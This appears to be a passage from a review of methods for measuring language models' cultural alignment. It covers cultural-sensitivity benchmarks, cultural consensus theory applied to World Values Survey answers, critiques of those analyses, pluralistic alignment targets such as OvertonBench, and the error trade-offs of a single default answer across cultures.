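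The score may still be somewhat too low. The contest accepted a short answer only if it matched a listed one after minor adjustments for spelling and grammar. Human checkers rated one team's system 18 percentage points higher on its Persian answers than the automatic scorer had. Some teams got perfect scores on parts of the older question set, which had been public since 2024. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspected that developers had trained models on those questions, and based their main results on the new ones alone.

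Liu and colleagues compared models' accuracy on BLEnD, which tests knowledge of daily life, with their survey scores in the 11 countries and regions that both covered. Models tended to be more accurate about places whose opinions they matched more closely, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.86 depending on the model, the task and how the answer distribution was obtained. This is weak evidence that one ability leads to the other, because it covers only 11 places and both abilities may depend on how much text about a country was in a model's training data.

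#### Noticing a custom without being asked

A model may be able to describe a custom but fail to take it into account when it matters. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in ten countries, including the United States, Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates. Of its 5,500 test cases, 1,000 concern culture. Each of these is an ordinary request containing a detail that would cause offence or legal trouble locally. For example, many people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw bread away, and a user might mention doing so while asking for help with something larger. Language models drafted the requests, and two native speakers per country chose the final ones.

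The score is the share of relevant replies in which the model recognised the problem. Another model, GPT-5.2, marked the replies, and its marks matched those of native speakers on 87.6% of a sample of 350. Among ten leading models from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 76.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick lowest, at 11.5%. The average score was 69.5% for American customs and 37.7% for Indian ones.

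Choi and colleagues also asked the models about the same customs in short, direct questions. Average recognition was 83.2%, compared with 49.9% when the custom was a detail in a longer request. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored almost the same on the direct questions (84.9% and 83.9%) but far apart on the longer requests (64.4% and 25.4%), a gap that a direct test alone would have missed.

The other 4,500 cases are disguised requests for harmful help, adapted to each country. Choi and colleagues used them to examine whether safer models are also more culturally sensitive. Across all ten models, those that complied with more of the harmful requests detected fewer cultural problems, with a correlation of −0.74. But most of this correlation came from three models with publicly available weights. Among the other seven, it was −0.27, which could easily be chance, although seven models are too few to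 rule out a real link. A model can also be safer than another but less culturally sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 2.8% of the harmful requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 43.4%, yet Gemini detected 76.1% of the cultural problems and Claude 68.2%.

Choi and colleagues tested 27 models built in nine countries, each on cases from its own country, and most detected fewer than 15% of the cultural problems. The best, South Korea's K-EXAONE, detected 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 89% of the same Korean problems. All three French models scored zero. Many of the 27 models are small, and larger ones generally did better, but the two largest, Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 and South Korea's A.X K1, scored only 13% and 7%. Some local models looked safe only because they failed to answer sensibly. France's CroissantLLM complied with just 8% of the harmful requests, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant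 or incoherent.

### The case against survey statistics

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, argue that researchers who use survey statistics to measure cultural alignment are "going astray". They hold that a culture consists of what a group recognises as its own, which is often unrelated to the social categories researchers use to sort survey answers. For example, Portuguese people love fado music whatever their level of education. They also object that the survey approach implies that a model can match at most one culture.

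They also criticize many knowledge tests. BLEnD uses largely the same questions for every country, which can lead to absurd ones, such as what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving. It also asks what people "usually" do, which encourages stereotypes, and its questions name the country, which real users seldom do.

Branco and colleagues' alternative is a set of 327 short factual questions in Portuguese. Students who had grown up in Portugal wrote them without naming the country. For example, a model asked in what year the republican revolution took place has to work out that the question is about Portugal. Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama 70B with further training in Portuguese, answered 39.8% correctly, compared with 25.7% for the original Llama. On a Portuguese version of BLEnD the two were almost level, at 51.7% and 50.0%. Branco and colleagues conclude that their test better separates models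 that specialise in a culture from those that don't.

In a further experiment, Branco and colleagues told the models to assume a Portuguese context. Llama's score rose to 63.3%, overtaking Gervásio's 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 35.8% to 77.7%. Llama therefore had at least as much knowledge of Portugal as Gervásio, but was less likely to treat a question in Portuguese as being about Portugal. The tendency to assume Portugal matters to Portuguese users, and a test that names the country would miss it. But it is distinct from both knowing about a culture and sharing its values.

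The main reply to Branco and colleagues is that the only answer key for values is what people say. Their guidelines tell question writers to stick to facts, and give "Who is right in the debate over the legalization of abortion?" as an example of a question to avoid. This rule is sensible for a quiz, but it excludes the disagreements that surveys exist to record. Liu and colleagues likewise point out that opinion questions have no single correct answer, and *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* treats alignment as always depending on whose views the model is compared with. Even BLEnD's answer key depends on what people say, since the correct option in its multiple-choice questions is the one that most local annotators gave.

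The objection that a model can match only one culture applies just to its default answers, since researchers can use persona prompts to compare one model with dozens of countries in turn. The fado example is more telling, because international questionnaires use the same questions everywhere and so miss much of what a people considers distinctively its own. A model could match Portuguese opinion on abortion to the percentage point without containing any information about fado. Detailed knowledge of fado, in turn, doesn't guarantee that a model will give Portuguese users Portuguese opinions rather than American ones.

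## Measuring agreement within a country

The scores described so far compare a model with a country one question at a time, so they ignore which respondents agree with each other. For example, two countries could both split 50–50 on each of ten yes-or-no questions. In one, everybody who says yes to the first question also says yes to the other nine, so there are two opposed camps. In the other, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. A model that matched the percentages would get a perfect score for both countries. Cultural consensus theory (CCT), by contrast, uses the pattern of agreement between individuals.

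### Working out the answers from the agreement

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed cultural consensus theory because anthropologists who ask villagers about plants or illnesses often don't know the right answers or which villagers are well informed. The theory assumes that people who know a subject agree with each other, while people who guess agree only by chance. Romney and colleagues cite a study in which the anthropologist Boster led people through gardens in an Aguaruna community and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with everyone else also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again.

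The theory makes three assumptions. One answer key applies to everybody in the group. People answer independently, so any agreement beyond luck comes from knowing the key. And each person has a fixed "cultural competence", D, which is the probability that they know the answer to any given question. A person who doesn't know guesses among the L options, so the probability of a correct answer is

D + (1 − D) ÷ L.

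Someone with a competence of 0.7 who faces five options will be right 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 5 = 76% of the time.

Without the key, nobody can count correct answers, but anyone can count how often two people give the same answer. For persons i and j, the theory predicts that this happens with probability

DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) ÷ L.

Removing the matches that come from guessing leaves the product DᵢDⱼ. Separating the two competences takes at least three people. Suppose A and B give the same answer to 86% of a set of true-or-false questions, A and C to 72.5%, and B and C to 70%. Correcting for guessing gives products of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives A's competence squared, 0.81. A's competence is therefore 0.9, B's is 0.8 and C's is 0.5.

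A larger group has more pairs of people than unknown competences, and real answers never fit every pair exactly. Romney and colleagues use factor analysis to find the competences whose products come closest to the observed table.

The competences then serve as weights for estimating the answer key. If a person with competence 0.8 says "true" and a person with competence 0.2 says "false", the probability that the answer is "true" is 0.857.

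To test the method, Romney and colleagues gave 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions to 41 students, whose real scores they could check. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real scores, and the estimated answer key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. The one error arose because most students wrongly believed that an actor called Burton starred in *Spartacus*. With only four students, two of whom did poorly, the method still got 37 answers right.

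#### Checking for a single culture

If everyone shares one answer key, a single number per person should account for nearly all the agreement in the table. A second strong pattern means that people don't all share one key. Romney and colleagues showed the difference with a survey in a Guatemalan town, where people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and then as needing hot or cold remedies.

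For questions about contagion, the main pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for 8%, and every respondent's answers correlated positively with the main pattern. All 24 people agreed, for example, that measles is contagious and arthritis is not. For questions about hot and cold remedies, the two largest patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and the answers of 11 of the 23 respondents correlated negatively with the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that the respondents had no coherent set of shared beliefs about which diseases need hot or cold medicine.

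They also warned that the questions must concern shared beliefs, "not idiosyncratic preferences", and that preferences would need different models. This matters for language models because many WVS questions ask what people prefer.

### Two pairs of respondents

When answers are ratings, researchers usually measure agreement with correlations. Pothugunta and Lalor take a table with one row per respondent and one column per question, and correlate every pair of rows to produce a square table of agreement between respondents. They then calculate the agreement table's first eigenvector, which captures its strongest pattern and contains one number, called a loading, for each respondent. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which measures the strength of its pattern. Variance explained (VE) is the first eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. It is the share of the agreement pattern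 that one common set of answers accounts for.

A respondent's competence is the absolute value of their loading, divided by the 99th percentile of all these absolute values. This division makes scores comparable between groups of different sizes. The consensus answer to a question is the average of everybody's answers, weighted by competence.

Four people are enough to show what VE measures. Suppose A1 and A2 answer identically, and so do B1 and B2, while the correlation between anyone in the first pair and anyone in the second is r:

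| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | r | r |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | r | r |
| B1 | r | r | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | r | r | 1 | 1 |

If r is between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues are 2 + 2r, 2 − 2r, 0 and 0, which add up to 4. VE is therefore (1 + r) ÷ 2, and the first eigenvalue is (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r) times the second.

With r = 0.8, VE is 0.9 and the ratio is 9. With r = 0.2, VE is 0.6 and the ratio is 1.5. Researchers usually treat a group as having a single culture if the ratio is at least 3, which in this example requires r to be at least 0.5 and VE at least 0.75. VE can be as high as 0.6 even when people agree completely within each pair and hardly at all between pairs. All four people have the same competence, so the consensus answer is the midpoint between the two pairs.

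A lower VE also doesn't always mean weaker evidence of a single culture. Suppose a large population has two equal camps, with a correlation of 0.4 between people in the same camp and 0.2 between people in different camps. VE is then only about 0.3 because individuals vary so much, but the ratio is about 3, so this population narrowly passes a test that the two pairs with a VE of 0.6 failed.

#### When strong agreement is really opposition

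If r is negative, the pairs tend to give opposite answers. With r = −0.8, VE is 0.9 and the ratio is 9, the same as with r = 0.8. The difference shows only in the signs of the loadings, which are positive for one pair and negative for the other. The usual test therefore also requires the loadings to be positive.

*Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) reports a real case from the United States Senate, based on 19 votes from 2005 and 2006 that interested the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. The first factor accounted for 92% of the variance, 25 times as much as the next. But more than half the senators had negative loadings on that factor, because the two parties were voting against each other.

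Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence removes the minus signs from the loadings. It would treat both loyal Democrats and loyal Republicans in the Senate votes as highly competent members of one culture, whose consensus lay somewhere between yes and no. Pothugunta and Lalor don't report how many respondents had negative loadings in their data, or the ratio of the first two eigenvalues, so readers can't tell which of their ten countries would pass the usual test.

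Failing the test can mean either that there are no shared beliefs or that there are several groups, each with its own. Mueller and Veinott's method searches for the number of groups that best explains the answers. It divided the senators into four groups that closely followed party lines, although it had no information about party.

The method found two groups in the Guatemalan answers on hot and cold remedies, where Romney and colleagues had found no coherent beliefs. The groups agreed about roughly half of the diseases. For the rest, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold remedies for noncontagious ones, and the other group did the reverse.

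Later versions of CCT allow more than one answer key. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* (Anders, Alario and Batchelder) provides software for a "multicultural" version that looks for subgroups in the answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) also starts from the possibility that subsets of a population hold incompatible consensuses. Such methods suit a country like Malaysia, where a researcher may want to know whether there are several cultures and who belongs to each. Pothugunta and Lalor instead used the single-key version for all ten countries.

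Even a group that passes the test may disagree on particular questions. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, represented each of 20 countries by four persona prompts, three for different age groups and one for the country as a whole, and gave them dilemmas about whom to spare in a car crash. Each country's four personas showed a single consensus but still split on about one dilemma in ten. Since one model played all four personas, some of their agreement must come from the model rather than the country.

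### Ten countries, twelve domains and ten models

Pothugunta and Lalor used CCT to compare agreement among people with agreement among models. They used the ten countries listed earlier, five labelled single-culture (such as Germany and Japan) and five labelled multi-culture (such as Malaysia and Peru). They took 146 questions from the seventh edition of the WVS, covering 12 domains such as religious values, corruption and migration. They dropped respondents with missing answers and any group of fewer than four questions.

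The ten models were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI, two Llama models, five Qwen models and Phi-3. All date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small. Pothugunta and Lalor put each question to each model in six wordings. Most wordings asked how someone from the country would answer, one asked for "a culturally appropriate answer", and another told the model that it was a citizen of the country responding to a survey. This produced 60 sets of answers per country, which they treated like answers from 60 survey respondents.

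Pothugunta and Lalor first added the models' rows to the human ones and calculated competence for people and models together. People had the highest average competence in five domains, including migration, well-being and social trust. In others, some models scored higher than people. For example, GPT-OSS 120B came closest to the consensus on corruption and religion, while Llama 3 70B did worst in several domains. Pothugunta and Lalor point out that a high score means closeness to the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge. An ordinary person has some unusual opinions, so a model that always gives a typical answer can seem more competent than a typical citizen.

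They then analysed people and models separately and compared the results with two measures. Consensus Consistency is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers are the same after rounding to the nearest option. The VE difference is the models' VE minus the people's, so a positive figure means that the models agree with each other more strongly than people do. These are the averages for each set of five countries:

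| Domain | Consistency, single-culture | Consistency, multi-culture | VE difference, single-culture | VE difference, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic values | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.082 | 0.139 |
| Ethical values and norms | 0.495 | 0.337 | −0.216 | −0.101 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.360 | 0.440 | −0.305 | −0.031 |
| Political culture and regimes | 0.487 | 0.238 | 0.040 | 0.151 |
| Political interest and participation | 0.405 | 0.490 | 0.034 | 0.071 |
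| Corruption | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| Migration | 0.650 | 0.250 | 0.085 | 0.121 |
| Security | 0.371 | 0.771 | −0.071 | 0.080 |
| Science and technology | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Religious values | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| Social capital and trust | 0.539 | 0.398 | −0.011 | 0.046 |
| Social values and stereotypes | 0.630 | 0.608 | 0.065 | 0.042 |

#### Three patterns

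Pothugunta and Lalor describe three patterns in these figures and call the one for corruption "consensus inflation". The survey asked how many people in each of five groups, including state authorities and journalists, are corrupt. The models' consensus matched the human consensus in 22 of 25 comparisons for the five single-culture countries and 20 of 25 for the five multi-culture countries. But the models agreed with each other more than people did, by 0.121 in the single-culture countries and 0.228 in the multi-culture countries. Religious values show the same pattern.

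On happiness and well-being, the models had a "consensus gap". In the single-culture countries, their consensus matched people's in only 9 of 25 comparisons, and their VE was 0.305 lower. In the multi-culture countries, it matched in 11 of 25, and the difference in VE almost disappeared.

On science and technology, the models agree with each other on answers that often differ from people's, which Pothugunta and Lalor call a "heterogeneity gap". The models matched people in 12 of 25 comparisons for the single-culture countries and 9 of 25 for the multi-culture ones, yet their VE was higher than people's by 0.150 and 0.202 respectively. The pattern is the same for economic values.

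In both sets of countries, models agreed less than people did on ethical values and norms, the domain closest to moral opinion, so the table doesn't show models agreeing too much on everything. The significance tests compare the two sets of countries and don't test whether any VE difference differs from zero, so the three patterns only describe averages.

#### What differs between the two sets of countries

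Pothugunta and Lalor tested both measures in all 12 domains and adjusted the results for the number of tests. Without an adjustment, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time, even if there were no real differences. The adjusted figure, q, is below 0.05 only if a difference would stand out even among 12 tests.

After this adjustment, consistency did not differ significantly between single-culture and multi-culture countries in any domain. The VE difference varied significantly between the two groups only for happiness and well-being, where it averaged −0.305 in single-culture countries and −0.031 in multi-culture ones (q = 0.036). Political culture and security were the next closest to significance, both with q = 0.093.

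The lack of significant differences in consistency isn't good evidence that the multi-culture and single-culture countries are alike. With only five countries in each set, even large gaps can fail to reach significance. On security questions, consistency was 0.771 in the multi-culture countries and 0.371 in the single-culture ones, but the difference wasn't significant (q = 0.132). On migration questions, the gap was as large in the other direction.

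The direction of the VE difference is more consistent. VE was higher for the multi-culture countries in 10 of the 12 domains, all except religious values and social values. But the data for every domain come from the same ten countries and ten models, so one peculiarity of the sample could push many domains in the same direction. If the domains were independent and either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time.

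#### Robustness checks

Pothugunta and Lalor repeated the analysis for each of the six wordings. Wording affected the results, especially for the single-culture countries, where some prompts gave widely varying results on security and well-being. They judged these effects small compared with the differences between domains and between the two sets of countries.

When each model was analysed separately, larger models generally had higher VE differences, while Qwen 7B and Phi-3 often had the weakest consensus, particularly on well-being, political culture and ethics. The choice of models therefore affects how much agreement the pooled analysis finds.

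These checks make it less likely that one odd prompt or model produced the results. They can't show whether the difference between the two sets of countries is related to culture, because every check uses the same countries, questions and labels.

### What the well-being questions ask

The domain's name is misleading. Its five questions ask how often, in the past 12 months, respondents or their families went without enough food, medicine, a cash income or a safe shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. The answer options run from "often" to "never". None of the questions asks whether people are happy or what they think makes a good life.

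Such questions violate the theory's first assumption, because no single answer key applies to everyone. If one Peruvian family went hungry last year and another didn't, both can answer correctly, and their different answers aren't a disagreement. The first family isn't less competent in Peruvian culture. On these questions, respondents score higher on "competence" when their hardships are more like those of their compatriots.

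The two sets of countries also differ in wealth. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in an online catalogue of survey data, shows that 95.4% of German respondents said they had never gone without enough food. IHSN's entries for other countries put the figure at 88.9% in the Netherlands, 72.5% in Japan and only 38.4% in Peru, where another 24.2% answered "sometimes". People in a rich country give similar answers because few of them are hungry, however many ethnic groups it has.

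The reported VE difference doesn't show whether the models changed or the people did. Suppose the models' VE were 0.40 in both sets of countries. The reported differences would then imply a VE among people of 0.705 in the single-culture countries and 0.431 in the multi-culture ones, so the whole effect would come from the survey respondents. Pothugunta and Lalor call the smaller gap in multi-culture countries a "substantial improvement in structural consensus fit", but the figures are equally consistent with the models doing no better and the people having more varied experiences of hardship.

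The correlation is also undefined for anyone who answers "never" to all five questions, because the formula then divides zero by zero. In Germany this could affect a large part of the sample. A model that correctly gave the majority's answer to every question about Germany would also have no defined correlation with anybody.

An analyst could leave such people out, but then the German figures would come almost entirely from those who had experienced some hardship or fear. If the analyst instead counted them as agreeing perfectly, VE would largely reflect prosperity. Pothugunta and Lalor don't say which they did. They acknowledge that when answers are perfectly uniform, the method gives a consensus near 1 but can't meaningfully estimate differences in competence, and that very divergent answers show no consensus. They regard both extremes as informative about the data rather than as failures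 of the method. On the well-being questions, though, uniform answers mainly reflect the fact that few Germans go hungry.

The only significant difference between the single-culture and multi-culture countries therefore provides poor evidence about cultural alignment. A fairer comparison would use questions about values and match countries by wealth and region.

### Why sixty rows are not a population

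The human answers come from people of different ages, faiths, incomes and ethnic groups, while the prompts name only the country. No model was told to answer as a Malaysian Chinese shopkeeper or a Quechua-speaking farmer in Peru, so the experiment tests only whether the models' answers for a whole country agree with each other.

The most sensible reply to "How would someone from Malaysia answer?" is probably the most common Malaysian answer. A model that gives that answer every time has followed the instruction well, but it will seem to have erased the disagreement among Malaysians. Pothugunta and Lalor set the temperature to 0, which makes a model more likely to repeat the same answer. Some of what they call consensus inflation may therefore result from asking 60 times how one typical person would answer.

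The rows aren't independent either, as the theory requires. Six of them come from each model, and half of the models belong to the Qwen family. A simple calculation shows how repetition can raise VE. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between any two people and also 0.3 between any two models. Among 1,000 people, VE is then about 0.30. If each model gives the same answers to all six wordings, its six rows correlate perfectly with each other, and VE for the 60 rows is

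0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

One-tenth of the entries in the models' table compare a model with itself. If a model's answers did not vary with the wording, these entries would produce a VE difference of 0.07 even when two different models agreed exactly as much as two different people. Five of the positive differences in the results are no larger than this. Real models vary their answers with the wording, so the true effect is probably smaller. It could not by itself explain the difference of 0.228 for corruption in the multi-culture countries.

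To imitate a population better, one could give the model many persona prompts with the same mix of sex, age, region and education as the survey sample. AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote such prompts for Egypt and the United States. The answers would still come from one model, but their spread would at least reflect how the model represents differences among Malaysians. One could then compare agreement within and between ethnic groups in the models' answers with the same figures for people.

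### Too few questions

Five questions are very few for this method. When respondents' answers to M questions are correlated, the answers can vary in at most M − 1 independent ways, so the agreement table has at most M − 1 eigenvalues above zero. The largest of these can't be smaller than their average, so VE can't fall below 1 ÷ (M − 1). This minimum is 0.25 with five questions, 0.33 with four (the fewest that Pothugunta and Lalor allowed), and 0.03 with 30.

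People who answered five questions at random would thus have a VE of at least 0.25. This minimum is the same for models and people who answer the same questions, so it alone doesn't create a difference between them. But it makes VE values hard to compare across domains with different numbers of questions.

In *Consensus Analysis's Undiscussed Sampling Issue*, Gatewood (2014) used simulations to study how many questions the method needs. He simulated groups of 30 respondents who knew half of the answers and guessed the rest. As he increased the number of questions from 6 to 30, the ratio of the first two eigenvalues rose almost linearly, although the respondents' knowledge stayed the same. With few questions, random guesses often matched by chance and looked like a second pattern. Average competence hardly changed, so Gatewood recommends reporting it before the ratio. He suggests a minimum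 of about 30 questions, and quotes Susan Weller, one of the creators of CCT, as recommending at least 20.

His simulations assume that every question has one right answer, and a large survey sample averages out some kinds of error that affect a sample of 30 people. But in the corruption, well-being and science domains, the correlation between each pair of people uses only five answers from each person.

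Correlations also ignore the general level of the answers. On the corruption questions, 1 means that none of a group's members are corrupt and 4 means that all of them are. Suppose one person answers 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 for the five groups and another answers 4, 3, 4, 3, 3. Their correlation is a perfect 1 because both think the same groups are more corrupt, even though their answers differ on every question. A high VE for corruption therefore means that respondents rank the groups similarly, but they may still disagree about whether corruption is rare or widespread.

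Consensus Consistency takes the level into account, but it also depends on the number of answer options. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten. Averages of 6.4 and 6.6 on the ten-point scale round to different answers and count as a mismatch, while averages of 2.6 and 3.4 on the four-point scale both round to 3 and count as a match. This could explain part of the gap between the two domains, since average consistency was 0.84 for corruption and 0.42 for science. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that they used a rough weighted average with rounding instead of a statistical model designed for ordered answers.

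### Treating countries as the respondents

*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), published by MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports on a study that used the same mathematics to describe a model's picture of the whole world, treating countries as the respondents. The researchers asked eight models about 170 countries in nine domains, such as food, religion, holidays and currency. For each model, they recorded the distribution of responses for every country, then built a table showing how similar the model's answers were for each pair of countries.

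They summarised each table with two numbers. Effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns in it, and the spectral gap ratio measures how widely countries share the main one. They give religion as an example of a domain that scores low on both, because a few large religions divide the world into separate blocks. House numbers also have few patterns, but nearly all countries share them. Currencies have many patterns and little overlap between countries.

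Food should show many local patterns but also considerable overlap between countries, since neighbouring countries often use similar ingredients and cooking methods. All eight models instead treated food like currency, as if each country had its own. Larger models did no better, and Llama 8B did better than Llama 70B.

The human standard came from 80 people across 16 regions of the world, who ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They ranked convenience foods among the least variable domains, and national dishes and currency among the most variable. Their ranking therefore supports the criticism of the models much more strongly for everyday food than for national dishes.

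## Deciding what one model should say to several cultures

Suppose 80% of people in culture A and 30% in culture B think a junior employee should correct a manager's mistake in a meeting. A company that offers one chat model to both cultures could make it always answer yes, always answer no, vary its answer, ask where the user works, or describe both views.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three targets for such a model. Under steerable pluralism, the model receives a question and an attribute, such as a culture or a political philosophy, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects the attribute. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a reference population does. Under Overton pluralism, it sets out all the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if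 the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

If a steerable model is told that the user works in culture B, it would probably advise the employee to keep quiet. But 30% of people in B would disagree, so it isn't obvious which answer is faithful to B. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

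A distributional model would say yes to users from B in 30 conversations out of 100. A researcher simulating a survey needs this behaviour, but it is odd in an adviser, because two colleagues from B could ask the same question and get opposite advice by chance.

An Overton-pluralistic reply would explain that some people would speak up at once, others would tell the manager privately afterwards, and others would say nothing. Such a reply needs space, so this target doesn't suit multiple-choice tests.

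Each target also requires a decision that survey data can't settle. For a steerable model, someone has to choose which attributes users may request, and a broad attribute such as "Russian" can produce a caricature. For a distributional model, someone has to choose a reference population, which is hard for a product used worldwide, and the model will repeat harmful opinions as often as that population holds them. An Overton model can present a poorly supported view as equal to a well-supported one.

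Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that training a raw language model to be a chat assistant reduces distributional pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers the partly reassuring explanation that some of the variety moves into individual answers. Assistants give longer answers, each covering what the raw model would have spread across several.

### Which targets researchers test

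Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works that were available by mid-October 2026. Only 29 of them had both a clear pluralistic target and an identifiable group of people to compare the model with. Some of these covered several combinations, so the counts add up to 38:

| Target | Undivided population | Countries or regions | Social groups |
|---|---|---|---|
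| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Country comparisons are therefore common for steerable and distributional pluralism, but none of these studies tested whether a model covers the range of views within particular countries. For two colleagues from different cultures who share an assistant, that test would matter most. Wu and Bodhwani used strict criteria, so related work may exist outside the table. They suggest putting the same contested question to several well-sampled groups and recording which views each group considers defensible.

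#### How OvertonBench scores coverage

One of the four Overton studies introduced a benchmark called OvertonBench. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each of them three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. A reply covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the reply an average rating of at least 4. The score for a question is

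number of viewpoints covered ÷ number of viewpoints found,

and a model's overall score is its average over all questions.

On gun control, for example, participants held six viewpoints. If a reply covers only the call for stricter laws, which 61% of participants supported, and a mixed position held by 5%, it scores 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version counts the people behind each viewpoint and gives the same reply 0.66. The unweighted score rewards a model for including small minorities, while the weighted one rewards it for satisfying most people.

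The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, which implies about six viewpoints per question, so the models typically covered a little over two. When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score rose only to 0.687. On the weighted version of the score, only DeepSeek V3 beat what a model would get by always covering only the largest viewpoint. The other seven must often have failed to satisfy even the largest group, perhaps because people who share a view still disagree about whether a reply represents it.

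Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report that models with better coverage tended to be those that had seemed more politically slanted in an earlier study. That correlation (−0.41) comes from seven models and could easily be chance.

A model can score high on coverage just by listing every possible view. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend also measuring validity, the share of a model's listed views that people actually support. If people hold six views and a reply lists those six plus four others, its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0.6. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) adds that including one group's view may lower another group's approval of the reply, and that long replies are harder to read.

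Developers can train a model to cover a range of views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for the share of reference views they covered and for not repeating themselves. One model with 3 billion parameters scored 46.7 on an automatic coverage test, while the original version scored 27.2 when told to give several perspectives. However, a language model had written the reference views and people had only reviewed them, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model covers the views of any real population.

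OvertonBench's range of views is also American, and a view that few Americans hold may be common in Egypt. An Overton reply for colleagues from both countries would need a survey in each country and a rule for views that are acceptable in only one.

### The cost of a single default

When the reply has to be a plain yes or no and nothing reveals the user's culture, a model needs a default. Let q be the share of conversations in which it says yes, and let its error for a culture be the distance between q and the culture's own share. The total error for A and B is

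|q − 0.8| + |q − 0.3|.

The total error is at least 0.5 because, by the triangle inequality, the distances from q to 0.8 and from q to 0.3 add up to at least the distance between 0.8 and 0.3. Any default q from 0.3 to 0.8 reaches this minimum, and any default outside that range gives a larger total. Changing the default within the range only moves error from one culture to the other. More data or a better model can't reduce the total below 0.5. For questions with more options, the total error is likewise at least the distance between the two cultures' response distributions.

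The bound no longer applies if the model can identify the user's culture, because it can then answer yes 80% of the time to users from A and 30% of the time to users from B. If it misidentifies the culture with probability e, its error is 0.5 in those cases and zero otherwise, so its expected error is 0.5e.

With equal numbers of users from A and B, any default between 30% and 80% has an average error of 0.25 per user, so guessing each user's culture and answering to match is better if the model guesses right more than half the time. If 70% of users come from A, always answering as A does has an average error of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. To do better than that, the model has to identify the user's culture correctly more than 70% of the time.

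Recognition also helps only if the model has good estimates of each culture's answers. Dao-Sy and colleagues point out that the countries furthest from a model's default generally have the least preference data to correct it.

### Three rules and three defaults

Suppose again that 70% of users come from A. The best default depends on how one combines the errors for the two cultures:

| Rule | Share of yes answers | Error for A | Error for B | Average error per user |
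|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least absolute error | 80% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Least squared error | 65% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Least worst-case error | 55% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Minimising absolute error sets the default to the majority culture's figure. Each step towards A's 80% reduces the error for 70% of users and increases it by the same amount per user for the other 30%. The default would stay at 80% if A had only 51% of the users, but would jump to the other culture's figure of 30% if A's share fell to 49%.

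Under squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, the best default is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. Each culture influences this default in proportion to its size.

Minimising the worst-case error puts the default halfway between the two cultures regardless of how many users each has, which favours the smaller culture. If only 5% of users came from B, the default would still be 55%, and the other 95% of users would get answers 25 points from their own culture's view.

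The rules also differ in how easily a group can manipulate them. If B's representatives claimed that nobody there says yes, the default would fall from 65% to 56% under squared error and from 55% to 40% under the worst-case rule. Both changes would bring it closer to B's true figure. Under absolute error it would stay at 80%, because that rule picks a weighted median, which B can't move by exaggerating. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that uses a median to limit manipulation by the people who label training data.

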